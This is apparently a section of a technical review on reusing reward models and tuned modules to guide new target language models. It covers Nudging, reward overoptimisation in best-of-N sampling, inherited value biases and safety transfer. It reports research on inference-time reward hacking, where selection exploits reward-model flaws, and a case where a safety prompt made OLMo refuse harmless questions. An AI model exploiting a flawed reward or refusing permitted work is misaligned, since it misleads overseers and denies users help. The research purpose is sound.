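A cut-off can improve results even if the module contributes nothing. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (Bendre, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) examines three methods meant to stop models from describing objects that aren't in an image. Each method subtracts the predictions that the same model makes when its instructions or its view of the image is degraded. Most of the improvement in captions came from the cut-off, which made sampling behave more like always choosing the most likely token. Replacing the subtracted signal with random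 noise of about the same size worked at least as well. None of these methods uses a tuned expert, so the result isn't direct evidence against preference modules, but a fair comparison needs a run with the cut-off and no module.

The noise in a log-ratio also depends on whether the two source models make the same errors, as *EpiCoDe* (2025) points out. If the errors in the expert's and the reference's log-probabilities have standard deviations $\sigma_e$ and $\sigma_r$ and a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of their difference is

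$$\sigma_e^2 + \sigma_r^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_e\sigma_r$$

If the expert's errors and the reference's errors each have a standard deviation of 1, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 0.45 when their correlation is 0.9, and 1.41 when they are uncorrelated. An expert probably shares many errors with the model it was tuned from, which is a reason to use that model as the reference. However, Wu and colleagues' Qwen2.5 target models did better with a reference more similar to the targets.

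Weighting is an alternative to a hard cut-off. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) multiply each log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities it compares. A rise from 5% to 50% then scores 0.63, while a rise from one in a million to one in 100,000 scores 0.000013. They tested the measure by tuning a Gemma model to favour ten words about authority, and the weighted score recovered those words better than the alternatives they tried. They used the score to compare models and did not use it to guide one.

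### When the target is better than the module

Combining two models can hold back the better one. In Liu and colleagues' programming tests, the better model was the expert, but if a team keeps an old module while upgrading its base model, the better model will increasingly be the target. Ordinary logit arithmetic changes the scores at every position, including those where the target was already right and the small models add nothing useful.

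Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024), in *Nudging*, let a small tuned model act only where the target is unsure:

1. The untuned target writes normally as long as its most likely token has a probability above a threshold, usually 0.3 or 0.4.
2. When the probability falls below the threshold, the small tuned model supplies the next word.
3. The target continues from there. If the small model would finish the answer within a few tokens, the software accepts its ending and stops.

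The method needs no reference model, and because the models exchange whole words, their tokenizers can differ.

The method works because untuned models tend to be uncertain where tuning would change the chosen token. Only 11% of positions fell below the 0.5 threshold, but they included more than 80% of the positions where the large tuned model's top-ranked token was outside the untuned model's top three. In the main tests, the small model supplied only about 10% of the tokens, mostly formatting and transitions such as "So, let's", while the target supplied most of the facts and reasoning.

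On samples from eleven tests, Nudging beat logit arithmetic by 4.8 points with Llama-2, 9.7 with Gemma-2 and 5.7 with OLMo. This doesn't prove that selectivity was the cause, since Nudging also uses the tuned model's word directly instead of adding a difference to the target's scores. With cached text, Nudging slowed a 70B target by about 15%.

Fei and colleagues also guided one target, Gemma-2-27B, with tuned models from three families, a comparison that most transfer studies lack.

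| Guiding model | Its own score on GSM8K | Guided target on GSM8K | Its own score on MMLU | Guided target on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 6.7 | | 17.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B, tuned | 63.8 | 74.6 | 57.5 | 66.8 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 25.5 | 65.3 | 40.9 | 67.0 |
| OLMo-7B, tuned | 14.1 | 43.3 | 49.8 | 64.4 |
| *Target tuned directly* | | *85.4* | | *75.1* |

On MMLU's knowledge questions, a guide from another model family did about as well as one from the target's own family. On school mathematics, the Gemma guide did clearly better, but it was also much better at mathematics by itself. The scores correlate with the guide's ability at least as closely as with its family. As with Llama 2, much of the gain comes from getting the untuned target to answer at all.

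Using a guide sparingly can avoid some damage from direct tuning. In one test, the model has to work out whether a coin shows heads after each of several people either flips it or leaves it alone. Large tuned models often answered that the chance was 50%. The guided version of Llama-2-70B scored 19 points higher than the directly tuned version, and the guided version of Gemma-2-27B scored 31 points higher.

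The method's weakness is that it relies on the target's confidence. If the target is confidently wrong, the small model never corrects it. Fei and colleagues' main tests used untuned targets, so they don't show whether low confidence is an equally good signal in tuned ones.

### Optimisation finds the module's mistakes

Lambert describes a learned reward as at best a stand-in for what people want, so developers have to limit how hard they optimise it. A limit that is safe with the source model may be unsafe with the target, depending on which mistakes the target makes. Suppose a reward model gives far too high a score to answers that repeat the question in bold type. If the source model does this once in 10,000 answers, best-of-512 sampling will include such an answer only 5% of the time. If the target does it once in 100 answers, the sample will include one 99% of the time, and the flawed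 answer will usually win.

Researchers have known about this rise and fall since at least 2022, when Gao and colleagues studied overoptimisation of reward models. Yu, Wu and Block (2026) show in *From Curiosity to Caution* how severe it can be with a recent model. They sampled up to 512 answers per question from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and used a public reward model to select one. On GSM8K, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and then fell to 71.5%. On BBH-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning questions, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

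They fix this by penalising unusual answers. A small network learns to predict the reward model's internal representation of the language model's typical answers. When the prediction is poor, the answer is probably unlike the training examples, so a multiple of the squared prediction error is subtracted from the reward. Training the network requires prompts and sampled answers but no labels, and in these experiments it used only GSM8K's training questions.

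| Selection among 512 answers | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BBH-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 71.5 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| Reward model with penalty | 81.1 | 10.1 | 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 80.3 | 11.9 | 22.1 |

The penalty helped on all three tests. On the two tests outside the training data, however, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical answer worked best. The reward did more harm than good there, and changing the penalty weight can't make a bad reward informative.

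Yu and colleagues use the language model's own typical answers as a stand-in for the reward model's training data, which is reasonable only if the two are similar. When the module comes from another model, the target model's typical answers may be exactly the ones that the reward model scores inaccurately, and the penalty would mark them as safe.

A simpler repair is to rely less on the highest score. Soft best-of-N draws one of the N answers with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda r}$, where $r$ is the answer's score. With $\lambda = 1$ and scores of 3, 2 and 1, the answers have chances of 67%, 24% and 9%, so an answer with an inflated score is not always chosen. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) presents HedgeTune, which finds the best $\lambda$ or N. It needs a sample of answers that have both the learned score and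 a trustworthy one.

HedgeTune relies on a theorem that true quality either moves in one direction or has a single turning point as selection gets stronger, so a developer can search efficiently for the best setting. The published theorem allows true quality to depend on the learned score in any way, but it doesn't hold that generally. For example, if the only good answers are those between the 50th and 90th percentiles of the learned score and those in the top 0.1%, best-of-3 picks a good answer 61% of the time, best-of-50 only 5%, and best-of-1,000 63%. The conclusion does hold if average quality has at most one turning point as the score increases. That is plausible for an ordinary reward model, but a developer can't assume it for a badly mismatched one, so testing a wide range of strengths is safer than testing one or two.

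Soft selection also has limited benefits. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested it on models that turn images and instructions into physical actions, and reports a modest improvement. With 75 candidates, no single setting was best for both completing the task and respecting the safety constraints under every type of scoring error.

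### Values inherited from the module's base model

A reward model keeps some of the leanings of the language model it starts from, even after preference training. Christian and colleagues used ten leading public reward models, built on Llama or Gemma, to score every token in the vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

Llama-based reward models gave relatively higher ranks to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and Gemma-based ones to words about relationships, such as "love". Among their ten highest-scoring tokens, the Gemma-based models had an average of five relationship words and no achievement words, while the Llama-based models had 3.7 relationship words and 2.3 achievement words. The original Llama and Gemma models showed the same difference in their word probabilities, even before assistant tuning.

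The public reward models differed in their training data too, so Christian and colleagues trained new ones from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B with identical data and settings. The gap between the two narrowed early in training, then stopped narrowing. More data reduced it, and about 100,000 preference pairs seemed enough to remove most of it. But a Qwen-based reward model still differed from both after 100,000 pairs. Two reward models from the GRM series showed a large gap after more than 630,000 pairs, perhaps because their training method is designed to preserve the base model's language abilities.

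GRM reward models were also among those that improved all six policies in Razin and colleagues' experiments. A module can therefore raise a target's scores while bringing in values its users never chose, and an average reward won't reveal this. Reward models may also be biased towards answers from their own lineage, which is a separate problem, though both come from the starting weights.

Subtracting the expert's own base model removes part of the inherited bias, but using an expert and reference from different families adds bias. In the weighted log-ratio from a Gemma model to a Llama model, "Freedom" had the highest score and "Love" nearly the lowest. A developer who used a Llama expert with a Gemma reference would add that difference to the target model, along with the effects of the expert's tuning.

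All of this evidence concerns scores for very short answers. It is unknown how much of the bias reaches the full answers of a target model trained or guided by these modules.

### Does safety behaviour carry over?

Liu and colleagues' results with Llama 2 showed that avoidance of toxic language transfers well, at least within a model family. Fei and colleagues found similar results for nudging on harmful requests. GPT-4o rated the guided models' answers to safety-critical prompts as much safer than the untuned models' answers and about as safe as those of the directly tuned models.

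Such tests can't distinguish a careful model from one that refuses too much. Fei and colleagues tested a fixed prompt with instructions and three worked examples as an alternative to Nudging. The prompt worked well with Llama-2 but made OLMo treat harmless questions as unsafe. OLMo refused to answer and scored zero on the coin puzzles. A prompt isn't a preference module, but the result shows that the boundary between safe and unsafe requests can move when the model changes. Strong guidance carries a similar risk, since Liu and colleagues' guided models gave fewer informative answers at high guidance strengths.

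One way to control the balance is to keep helpfulness and harm apart. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* uses a reward $r$ for helpfulness and a cost $c$ for harm, and ranks answers by

$$r(x,y) - \lambda\, c(x,y)$$

Suppose a riskier answer has a reward of 3 and a cost of 2, and a safer one has a reward of 2 and a cost of 0.5. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the riskier answer scores higher, 2 to 1.75. With $\lambda = 1$, the safer one scores higher, 1.5 to 1.

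The developer sets a limit on the average cost and samples the target's answers to a small set of prompts. Raising $\lambda$ never raises the expected cost, so a binary search finds the value that just meets the limit. A new target that writes riskier answers will need a larger $\lambda$, even if the reward and cost models stay the same, so the developer has to recalibrate $\lambda$ for each new target.

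The limit applies to the average, so individual answers can exceed it. The theory covers only the choice among whole answers, and token-by-token guidance follows it approximately. The calibration can be wrong if users' prompts differ from the developer's or if the cost model scores the target's answers incorrectly.

Fei and colleagues also warn that the same kind of guidance could transfer harmful tuning to a larger model.

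### Choosing among several imperfect modules

Developers often have several reward models to choose from and don't know which suits the new target model. Huang and colleagues propose using new comparisons to choose. Each candidate reward has an optimal policy under the usual KL penalty, and these policies compete with the model being trained.

The theory behind this uses coverage, which measures how well one policy's samples include the answers that another policy would give. If a policy almost never writes the answers that the ideal policy prefers, its samples teach the target little about them. With $\pi^*$ for the ideal policy, the coverage coefficient of a policy $\pi$ is the average of $\pi^*(y)/\pi(y)$ over answers from $\pi^*$. It is 1 when the two policies are the same, and larger values mean worse coverage. Huang and colleagues prove that, for rewards between 0 and $R$,

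$$\text{coverage coefficient} \;\le\; 1 + \kappa\big(e^{2R/\beta}\big)\,\frac{J(\pi^*) - J(\pi)}{\beta}$$

Here $J$ is the average true reward minus the KL penalty, and $\kappa(x)$ is close to $x$ when $x$ is large. A policy with nearly the best $J$ therefore can't miss the good answers entirely, so a developer can choose a source policy by $J$ alone. Without the KL penalty, $J$ would not be enough, because two policies can earn almost the same reward with completely different answers.

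The bound is weak as a numerical guarantee. With $R = 1$ and a gap of 0.1 in $J$, the coefficient is at most 1.9 when $\beta = 1$, but it can be as large as about 485 million when $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting.

The practical version replaces $J$ with win rates, which take much less work to estimate. It uses labels to measure how often each source policy's answers beat the target model's, and the target then learns from the answers of the source policy that wins most often. Because the comparison is with the target as it currently stands, a source that helps early in training can drop out once the target has overtaken it. Huang and colleagues tested the method by training T5, an older Google model, to write summaries, so the method's value for current assistants is still unproven.

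A developer who doesn't want to train anything can still use the idea. Each candidate module selects the answer it ranks highest from the same set of the target model's answers, and people compare the selections without knowing which module made them.

### Testing a new pairing

A test of a new pairing should separate the module's contribution from everything else that changes with it:

1. Run the target without the module, using the same prompts, chat template, sampling method and plausibility cut-off. Run the old tuned model as well, and a directly tuned target if the budget allows. A short tuning run with a small adapter can give a rough idea of what direct tuning would achieve.
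2. Collect new answers from the target, both with and without guidance. Have people compare pairs of them, or check them with a program where the task permits, and count how often the module prefers the better answer. If it is right about 70% of the time, 200 pairs give a margin of error of about 6 points, and 800 pairs about 3.
3. Try a wide range of strengths, including zero, and several values of N for best-of-N. Judge the results with the new labels, since the module's own score will usually keep rising. Confirm the chosen setting on prompts that played no part in choosing it.
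4. Test harmful requests separately from harmless ones that resemble them, and record wrong refusals as well as unsafe answers.
5. If agreement is clearly lower than on the source model's answers, retrain the module on pairs that include the target's answers. Then repeat the earlier steps, because a retrained module produces different guided text.

For long answers, it helps to measure agreement near the beginning and near the end. If a module's scores are accurate for the first few hundred tokens but not for later ones, the module may only need to stop acting earlier. With a process reward model or a value function, the developer should have the target model finish a sample of partial answers and compare its success rate with the module's scores.

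The pattern of results suggests what to change. If agreement is good but guided answers are poor, the likely causes are the strength, the cut-off or a tokenizer mismatch. If agreement is good but training barely changes the target, the module's scores for the target's answers may be too close together. If agreement is no better than chance, lowering the strength only hides the problem, and the developer should retrain the module or choose another one.
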